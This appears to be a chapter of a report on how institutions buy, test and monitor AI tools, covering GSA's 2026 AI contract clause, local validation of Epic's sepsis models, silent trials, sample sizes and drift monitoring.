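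An institution may properly review a subscription product at the start, but the contract then renews automatically, and by the third renewal the product may use a different model. A free trial skips the purchasing process because there is nothing to pay. An employee clicks to accept the vendor's terms, which may allow the vendor to keep or learn from whatever the employee types in. By the time the team asks for money to continue, it already depends on the tool, and a reviewer who refuses will be taking the tool away from colleagues who like it.

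There is little documentation of how much AI comes in by each route, so an institution has to check for itself. Its finance staff can search card payments and renewals for AI vendors, and its IT staff can switch off new AI features until someone has classified the use. Contracts can also require vendors to announce AI features before switching them on.

### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government buy from, and it has tried to add some of the rights that buyers lack. It published drafts of an AI clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It became mandatory in new contracts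 on 19 October. The clause is formally a deviation from GSA's regulations and remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes a full rulemaking.

The final clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data pass through it. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools among the products covered. This leaves a big gap for high-stakes decisions, because a sepsis alarm, a fraud score or a face-matching app may not contain an LLM. An agency that buys one without an LLM gets none of the rights below from this clause.

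**Data use.** The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the government the owner of whatever its staff put into the system and whatever came out. It barred vendors from using these data to train models or in marketing or other business decisions. The June draft kept the training ban, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause lets firms that provide hosting, support or security access the data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and anything custom-made for the government, including fine-tuned model weights and backups, and document the deletion.

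**Documentation.** Under the March draft, an agency could request documents on how the system reaches decisions, its known biases and limits, its performance, and anything else it needed for the impact assessment OMB requires. The draft covered only "existing" commercial documentation, so a vendor that had never measured its error rate would not have had to do so. It also protected the confidentiality of vendors' documents, which addresses their worry about competitors. In June GSA added that vendors need not reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. The final clause still lets agencies request documentation and testing methods.

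**Notice of changes.** The vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes outputs more biased, less truthful or less accurate, or that weakens the system's safeguards. Because the seven days start only when the vendor identifies the change, the vendor could comply even if the change had harmed people for months before anyone noticed it.

**Access to successor models.** Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the government run the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that "reasonable efforts" is no guarantee. The duty is weaker still when the model belongs to a third company, because the vendor then only has to pass on that company's retirement notice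 within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it exists.

Zava gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which notified developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used its full five business days would have left its government customer about 54 days to test the successor, fix what broke and retrain staff. That is feasible for an agency that already has a set of test cases. Zava argues that an agency without one could not use that time to evaluate the new model.

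Thirty days is also short for learning from live cases. A hospital that sees 200 patients with sepsis a year will see about 16 in that time, far too few to reveal a moderate drop in sensitivity. To detect one, it would have to run both versions on past cases, which it can do only if it has kept them in a form the new version can read.

The government may run its own automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) on the system as its staff use it. This matters because a vendor's demonstration may run on a different version, or without the settings and documents the agency has added. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its benchmarks secret so that vendors could not tune their products to them. The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time.

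A system that carries out several steps by itself must also provide a summary of the steps it records, showing, for example, which sources it retrieved and which model handled the request. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency can use it to check whether the system consulted a claimant's medical report, but not to establish why the system gave the report little weight.

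### What changed between the drafts, and who objected

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Products with an LLM as a material feature |
| Tools for government testing | Vendor must provide them | Vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Successor access | Reasonable effort, 30 or 15 days | The same |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying them | The same |
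| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Vendor's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | No cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

Sellers complained mainly that the March draft applied too broadly. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, proposed sorting AI use into incidental, supporting and core, and applying the clause only to core use, where AI makes decisions or produces what the government is paying for. Exempting incidental uses such as a spelling checker makes sense, but the association would also have exempted "supporting" workflows, which aid the work without driving it. A vendor could describe much decision support that way.

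The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors, but GSA's final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI in them. The clause therefore applies to some of the AI that enters agencies through existing software. OMB's memorandum leaves such products out, so an agency may have contractual rights over an AI feature that it has no duty to classify.

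Small vendors had a different problem, which the law firm Baker Botts illustrated with a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have made the company answer for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, although its only agreement with that supplier was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the equivalent duties in the June draft unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights, because those developers may have no relationship with the contractor. The chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and vendors now have to pass the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Not all larger companies were satisfied, and Palantir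 had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

The objections about scope and suppliers were fair, but both resulting changes move risk back to the buyer. If neither the contractor nor the agency can bind the company that trained the model, neither can make it explain changes to the model.

Civil-society groups worried most about politics. The March draft required AI systems to be neutral and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. Four groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), objected to the neutrality principles, and most of that language is gone from the final version. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calling the final version a better balance that still gives officials "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry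 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase McSherry said could mean very different things to different people.

This affects safety as well as free speech. The right to test and suspend a tool is the strongest right a buyer can get from such a contract, and it works best when both sides know what counts as a failure. If an official can suspend a tool for its ideology without defining "ideology", vendors have a reason to work on pleasing officials when it would be better to work on reducing errors.

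### Three ways to regain control

An institution that wants more control can negotiate a better contract, buy jointly with other institutions, or run the system itself. Running it can mean hosting a vendor's finished product or building a new one. The table lists these two separately because their costs differ so much.

| Remedy | Main costs | Control it restores | What the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
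| Stronger contract terms | Legal work, perhaps a higher price, staff to use the rights | Data use, notice, testing, exit | Training data, outcome, choice of model |
| Pooled purchasing | Coordination, delay, less tailoring | The same rights for buyers too small to win them alone | The same |
| Hosting a vendor's product | Hardware, security, engineers on call | Timing of updates, logs, location of data | Usually training data, outcome and model |
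| Building the system | All the costs of hosting, plus data, developers and years of upkeep | Everything, in principle | Nothing, unless the builder starts from someone else's model |

Better contract terms are the cheapest option, and every buyer should at least ask for them. A hospital could copy the structure of GSA's clause into its next renewal and extend it to scoring tools as well as LLMs. It could also ask for two things that the final clause doesn't guarantee: notice before a harmful change reaches patients, and the right to stay on the old version until the new one has passed the hospital's own tests. A vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals from one system may refuse the second, since supporting many versions is expensive. Asking is still worthwhile, because the hospital will learn how much warning it can expect.

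Vendor lock-in weakens these rights by making it harder for the buyer to leave. After a few years, a hospital's records may be in the vendor's format, its engineers will have connected the product to other software, and its staff will have learned what a given score means on their wards. A threshold tuned for one product does not carry over to another, so a hospital that switches has to repeat its local tests. A vendor that knows this can raise its price or ignore complaints.

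To prevent lock-in, the March draft required open data formats, banned formats that needed extra licences, and obliged vendors to let agencies export their data with enough structure to rebuild them in another system. It also made the government the owner of any custom version of a model, but the vendor kept the base model, and a custom layer may be useless without it. A buyer can also become locked in to a vendor's testing tools. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its evaluation service for the same November day on which Anthropic retired its model, so a team that relied on both had to rebuild its tests when it needed to run them.

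Pooled purchasing helps buyers with little bargaining power. A rural hospital cannot make a large vendor change its standard terms, but a purchaser for a whole government sometimes can. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA designed its clause for its government-wide contracts, so an agency with no AI lawyer gets the same terms as the largest department. Pooling can also lower prices. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that a Maryland firm agreed to give government customers significant discounts on licences and pilots through September 2028.

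The discount creates a risk, because a cheap pilot makes it easy to acquire a tool that nobody has classified. Pooling also spreads mistakes. If the central purchaser forgets to ask for version numbers, no agency on the contract gets them. A shared contract also can't establish that a tool works at a particular hospital, so the pool's members should share test methods and results as well as prices.

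Hosting the software gives the buyer control over when it changes. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data to help commanders identify targets and plan operations. NATO has stated that it controls revisions to its version. If the arrangement works as stated, NATO can test each revision before anyone relies on it and prevent the software from changing in the middle of an operation.

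NATO's statement covers only who approves a revision. If NATO finds a fault, it still depends on the vendor to fix it, unless it has the source code and people who understand it. Refusing an update is also risky, because the same package may contain a security fix. A host therefore needs engineers who can judge updates quickly. An institution without them will either accept every update or run old software with known security flaws.

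An organisation that hosts a publicly downloadable model avoids depending on a single vendor, but how much it can see and change depends on what the developer has published. GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, from fully open ones, whose code and training data are also public. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep it unchanged or retrain it on an outcome it chooses, but still can't check whether the original training data included patients like its own.

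Only an institution that builds its own system can choose the training data and the outcome from the start. If the benefits agency with two districts built its own fraud tool, it could remove the distortion by training the tool on randomly chosen investigations. It would need thousands of them, because at a fraud rate of 2%, 5,000 investigations would find only about 100 frauds. Few institutions will pay for that, and a badly built in-house tool can be worse than a decent commercial one. Most can realistically only buy on the best terms they can get, jointly if they are small, and host only the few tools where an unannounced change could kill someone.

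## Testing a tool on local cases before it is used

A buyer can measure how well a product works on the buyer's own cases, even if it cannot inspect or change the product. Doing this before anyone relies on the tool is called local validation. Buyers need local validation even when the vendor is candid, and many vendors give them no performance figures.

### Why a vendor's figures may not hold

The hospital in the earlier example, with 10,000 admissions, might test a tool on its own patients and find 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity, compared with the vendor's figures of 80% and 90%. The tool would then find 120 cases and raise 1,470 false alarms, so only 7.5% of its alerts would be correct.

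| | Vendor's figures | Lower accuracy locally | Vendor's accuracy, half as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Found | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 980 | 1,470 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

In the last column, the tool is as accurate as the vendor claims but the complication is half as common, and again 7.5% of alerts are correct. So a hospital that only counts how many alerts were correct cannot tell whether the tool is worse or its patients are healthier. It also has to look for complications the tool did not flag, which is more work because nobody has a list of them.

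Prevalence is the easiest difference to allow for, since it appears in the formula for positive predictive value. Differences in patients, records and working practice are harder to allow for, because they can change sensitivity and specificity. A fraud tool trained on online claims may do badly in a district where clerks type in paper forms and leave fields blank. A model that uses doctors' antibiotic orders to predict sepsis will seem to work best where doctors are already quick to suspect sepsis.

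### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Its score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those involved sepsis.

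The study also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a much higher AUC. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert was less useful for the other 660.

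Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*. That is true, but the model missed 67% of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. Hospitals bill differently, so a model trained on billing codes partly learns the billing practices of the hospital they came from.

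Later studies suggested why the model performed poorly. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. When another Michigan team used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its inputs included antibiotics, so it had probably been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

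Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that hospitals could fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

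| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity of the four sites, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

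Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complex and more common at specialist centres. Laboratory routine also affected the results, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. These made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, though doctors had presumably recognised many of them already.

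### Testing on past records

The easiest first step is to run the tool on past cases whose outcomes the institution already knows. If the vendor allows it, a hospital can test the tool on several years of patient records in a few days, try different thresholds, and include enough rare cases to judge how well the tool performs on them. If the tool does badly, the hospital can send it back to the vendor before clinicians have spent any time on it.

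Testers first have to decide what counts as a true case. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, retrained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing anyone the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Under a definition common in research, there were 5,832 cases and about 11% of the model's flags were correct. The figures were 2,366 cases and about 7% under a definition used for hospital quality reporting, and 3,881 cases and about 6% under one meant for public health surveillance. A vendor can truthfully quote whichever result looks best, so the hospital should choose the definition closest to the patients it wants to treat sooner, and do so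 before seeing the results. Someone should also read a sample of records, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35, to check that the computer's labels match what happened.

The testers should also discard every score that came after doctors had begun to act, or they may repeat the mistake of crediting the model for what doctors already suspected. Dutta and colleagues found that dropping scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference. But under the research definition, dropping those from after the first lactate test, which doctors order when they are worried about sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

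Past records cannot show whether the tool will get the same data in time when it is in use. Staff may enter a blood pressure reading at noon but time-stamp it 9 a.m., so a test on the finished record will treat the reading as available three hours before the tool could have used it. Past records also leave out cases that the old system missed. A sepsis definition that requires antibiotics will not count a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed, just as the benefits agency's files left out fraud that nobody had investigated.

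### The silent trial

In a silent trial, which Duke requires for its models, the model runs on live cases but its output is still hidden. The model stays unchanged throughout, as specified in *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology. The trial can reveal faults in the institution's own data feed, and a Toronto children's hospital found a serious one this way.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for both barely helped. The main cause was the file format.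 The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model slightly different inputs even after the same processing. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

No doctor had seen the false results, so no child had an unnecessary operation because of them. A buyer of a finished product would have seen the same collapse but might have needed the vendor to find the cause.

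A silent trial also lets a hospital estimate how many alerts its nurses will face, provided it counts alerts as nurses would. At Tufts Medicine, three hospitals in the Boston area, the second version of Epic's sepsis model ran silently for eleven weeks without local fine-tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 31,951 stays, scored in two ways. The first method counted each stay once, by whether the model had ever raised an alert at the relevant time. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6%, and 14.5% of flagged stays were septic, or six false alerts for each true one. The second method scored the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.86 under the first method, and there were 24 false alerts for each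 true one.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come when the patient was about to deteriorate. A hospital therefore has to test its muting rule too, even though the rule doesn't change the vendor's model.

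Silent trials vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against the actual condition of patients on the ward. There were no formal guidelines for running such a trial. Outside medicine, this check against reality can be the main expense, since a benefits agency that silently runs a fraud score would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including claims the score had not flagged.

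According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), a silent trial can test delays, missing data and coverage, but benefit and needless follow-up require a separate comparison. Nobody acts on the tool during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether anyone benefits from it.

### Limited live use and comparison of outcomes

The next step is to show the output to a small group, such as one ward or one claims office, for a fixed period and with conditions for stopping written down in advance. This exposes problems that only appear when people are involved. Alerts may reach a nurse who has no authority to order the blood test, or two systems may warn about the same patient. (Whether staff notice when the tool is wrong needs a test of its own.)

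Accuracy figures become less trustworthy once a model is live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient fit the definition of sepsis, so the alert is counted as correct partly because of the care it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which used data from after the new model went live. They found that the rate of sepsis had not changed, which is some reassurance. A useful alert can also look like a false one if early antibiotics prevent sepsis from developing.

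The institution then has to find out whether people are better off with the tool than without it. Comparing outcomes before and after launch gives only weak evidence. In one such study of Epic's model, discussed by Dutta and colleagues, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. The study identified patients from billing codes, and staff who had just been told to watch for sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

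A fairer comparison is between people randomly chosen to use the tool and people working without it over the same period. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, made this comparison in 2025 with a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). For the other half, the tool ran in the background without showing its warnings, so Penda could see when it would have warned them and compare similar visits. Clinicians with access may pass on what they learn from the tool to colleagues without it, which would make the two groups more alike and the tool look less useful than it is.

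Few deployers can measure deaths this way. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 7% and 12% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A trial needs about 3,200 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. If 2% of admissions have sepsis, the trial would need about 320,000 admissions, which would take more than a century at a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year. A single hospital can realistically measure an outcome the alert affects more directly, such as the time until antibiotics, and should look to large trials for evidence on survival.

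Such trials are rare. Only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). The case for the whole sequence of tests also rests more on failures like Epic's than on proof that institutions that follow it do better. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and concluded that recommendations for governing clinical AI had advanced faster than evidence on how hospitals carry them out.

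### How many cases a test needs

The number of true cases limits how precisely a hospital can estimate sensitivity. If *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* the margin of error, the number of true cases needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

cases = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases. At 2% prevalence, finding them takes about 12,300 admissions. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would need about four years, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

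A smaller test can still detect a large shortfall in performance. In one year the hospital sees about 60 cases, enough for a margin of error of 10 points. If the tool caught 36 of them, plausible sensitivities would range from about 48% to 72%, which rules out the 80% the vendor promised. A tool as poor as Epic's first version at Michigan would catch about 7 of the first 20 cases, so four months of admissions would be enough to reject the vendor's figure.

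A hospital can measure false alarms much sooner than missed cases, because almost every patient is a non-case. One month brings about 245 non-cases, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 4 points. The hospital can therefore learn within weeks whether its nurses could cope with the alerts, but it needs far longer to learn how many cases the tool misses. An impatient committee may approve the tool based on its false-alarm rate alone.

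A shortage of cases affects fairness checks most, because each group needs its own 246 cases. Even Tufts, with 1,049 septic stays, had only 77 involving Black patients. Measured sensitivity for them was 59.7%, plus or minus about 11 points. For patients under 34 it was 35.2%, based on 54 cases. That margin is also wide, but the figure is so far below the overall 62% that the hospital should not rely on the tool for young adults.

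### Pooling tests and using outside laboratories

Hospitals with too few cases to test a tool alone can test it together. Five hospitals with 3,000 admissions a year each would reach 12,300 in about ten months. They do not need to share patient records. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each site and pooled only the results.

Pooling works best when the hospitals are similar, and each should still report its own numbers. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases and the other three systems more than 60%, so the average across the four might not have been accurate for any of them. A small hospital with few cases could use the pooled results as its main estimate and check whether its own cases look roughly like those of its peers.

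An outside assurance laboratory could test a product once on behalf of many buyers. It could employ the statisticians that a rural hospital cannot afford, and compare rival products on the same cases. A competent laboratory with records from several hospitals might well have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model before hundreds of hospitals installed it. But a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has an incentive to please them. An outside laboratory also could not have found the fault in Toronto, which came from one hospital's image files. A laboratory's report could replace much of the testing on past records, but each hospital would still have to run a silent trial on its own data feed.

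### What changes with language models

The methods described so far assume that the tool gives a score or a flag, which is either right or wrong. A language model that summarises a disability claim produces a page of text, which can contain nineteen accurate sentences and one seriously harmful error. Such tools are no longer rare. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI within their records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

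Before the test, the institution has to write down which errors count and how serious each one is. For claim summaries, these might include an invented diagnosis, an omitted limitation, and a "not" wrongly added or left out. Two people who know the work should then mark the same outputs separately, because if they often disagree, the score depends more on who marked the outputs than on the model. The useful result is the share of summaries with at least one serious error, since an average quality mark would hide a single serious error in an otherwise accurate summary.

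The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so one run per case is too few. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on a particular file one time in ten. A single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, and five runs have a 41% chance. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes three tiers for a tool in use: the system relies on a single run, compares five runs for consistency, or hands every case to a clinician. The hospital calibrates the scheme on its own cases and judges it by the lower end of a confidence interval, which guards against a lucky result in a small sample. The researchers tested the scheme on past cases with simulated patients and did not count the time clinicians would spend on review. Agreement between runs is also limited evidence that an answer is correct, since a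 model can make the same mistake five times.

Silent trials need some redesign when the tool is a chatbot, because a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a question. At Singapore General Hospital, five nurses and five junior doctors tested one that advises on preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how they made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot, then recorded whether its advice matched the senior physician's. This keeps the advice from affecting patients, but people who have already decided may ask better questions than people who are stuck.

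Finally, the institution should record which model version, prompts and source documents it tested, because a result applies only to that combination. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that vendors release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents the model draws on change over time. For high-risk uses, the framework recommends running the model alongside existing work before anyone acts on its output. Where the output directly influences users, the framework suggests a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

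### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures on how many deployers test their tools come from an annual survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those users, 80% had models from their records software supplier. 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own or their health system's data, and 74% had tested at least some for bias.

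A widely quoted paper in *Health Affairs* gives much lower figures for 2023 than the federal analysis of the same survey. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the paper, *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the federal analysis, 80% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 73% for bias, but only 63% and 44% had tested all or most of them. The paper probably used this stricter count, since its figures are almost the same. By 2024 the stricter figures had risen to 71% and 57%.

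The stricter count is more relevant to patients, because the looser one includes any hospital that tested its scheduling model but not its sepsis alarm. Even the stricter count may overstate how many hospitals test their models properly, because hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those surveyed responded, and nobody asked whether a test had enough cases to give a reliable result. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI in its latest questionnaire, but the 2024 answers appear to be the newest published.

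Of the independent hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 41% had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that the *Health Affairs* study suggested cost and lack of technical capacity were among the reasons hospitals skip such tests. A hospital group can test a model once, on far more cases than a single hospital sees, and share the results among its members, while an independent hospital has to find its own cases and statistician.

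## Monitoring and re-testing a tool in use

A hospital that has tested a tool properly knows how well it worked with the patients, records and software version at the time. The tool's performance can later change because the cases, the data, working practices or the tool itself have changed. This is called drift. The hospital has to notice it, find the cause, and decide whether to repair the tool or stop using it.

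### Four causes of drift

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. Within three weeks, the number of hospital patients had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may well have been right, but they still meant more work for nurses.

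At Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in brain scans dropped to zero. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a change in data entry that gave the scans a new description, which the routing software did not recognise. A tool that stops is easy to notice, so this failure was less dangerous than that of the Toronto kidney model, which kept running on the wrong type of image file.

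A change in clinical practice can make a model less accurate. For example, a sepsis model may treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that such a model would get worse if a hospital told its doctors to order the test more often. The new policy might be good for patients, and whoever wrote it may not know that the model depends on those orders.

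Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial breast-screening product on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The product scores each examination from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 642 for the old one. But it also gave the top score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, up from 774, and it gave a lower score to 11 cancers that the old version had scored 10. Most clinics would want this vendor update, but a clinic that gives extra attention only to examinations scoring 10 should know about those 11 cancers before it switches.

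### Why a useful tool can seem to get worse

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients a month, 40 of whom would go into septic shock under ordinary care. At first the staff ignore the flags, 40 patients go into shock, and 40% of flags look correct. A year later the staff treat every flagged patient at once, and the flags help them prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Now only 10% of flags look correct, although the tool has not changed. If the vendor retrained the model on these records, the model would learn to rate such patients as fairly low-risk.

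Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied how to monitor a tool when its alerts lead to treatment that changes patients' outcomes. A simple approach is to look only at patients who received no extra treatment, since the alert did not alter their outcomes. But these patients are mostly low-risk, so the tool's overall error rate or AUC in this group can be misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk, checking, for example, whether about 20% of those given a 20% risk still deteriorate.

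This comparison works only if doctors decide whom to treat using just the score and other recorded facts, or if their unrecorded reasons distort the comparison by the same amount throughout. Both conditions are hard to verify. The method also needs some untreated high-risk patients, and there may be almost none if clinicians trust the tool completely.

A bank has a harder version of the same problem because it refuses loans to applicants with bad scores and so never finds out which of them would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of them, at some cost. A hospital can't leave a random sample of flagged patients untreated, but it can ask a clinician to judge some flags using only what the record contained when they were raised.

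### What to record and who should act

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. It covers whether the system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each tool's plan names the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and what that person must do if a measure changes. Mayo's radiology team checks its tools daily, weekly and yearly. A hospital could combine the two approaches for a sepsis alarm:

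| How often | What staff check | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Failed runs, missing inputs, software version | IT engineer |
| Weekly | Number of alerts, spread of scores, share of alerts that staff dismiss | Data scientist |
| Monthly | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, match between predicted and actual risk | Data scientist and clinical lead |
| Yearly | Results by patient group, time to treatment, users' opinions, whether anyone still needs the tool | Governance committee |

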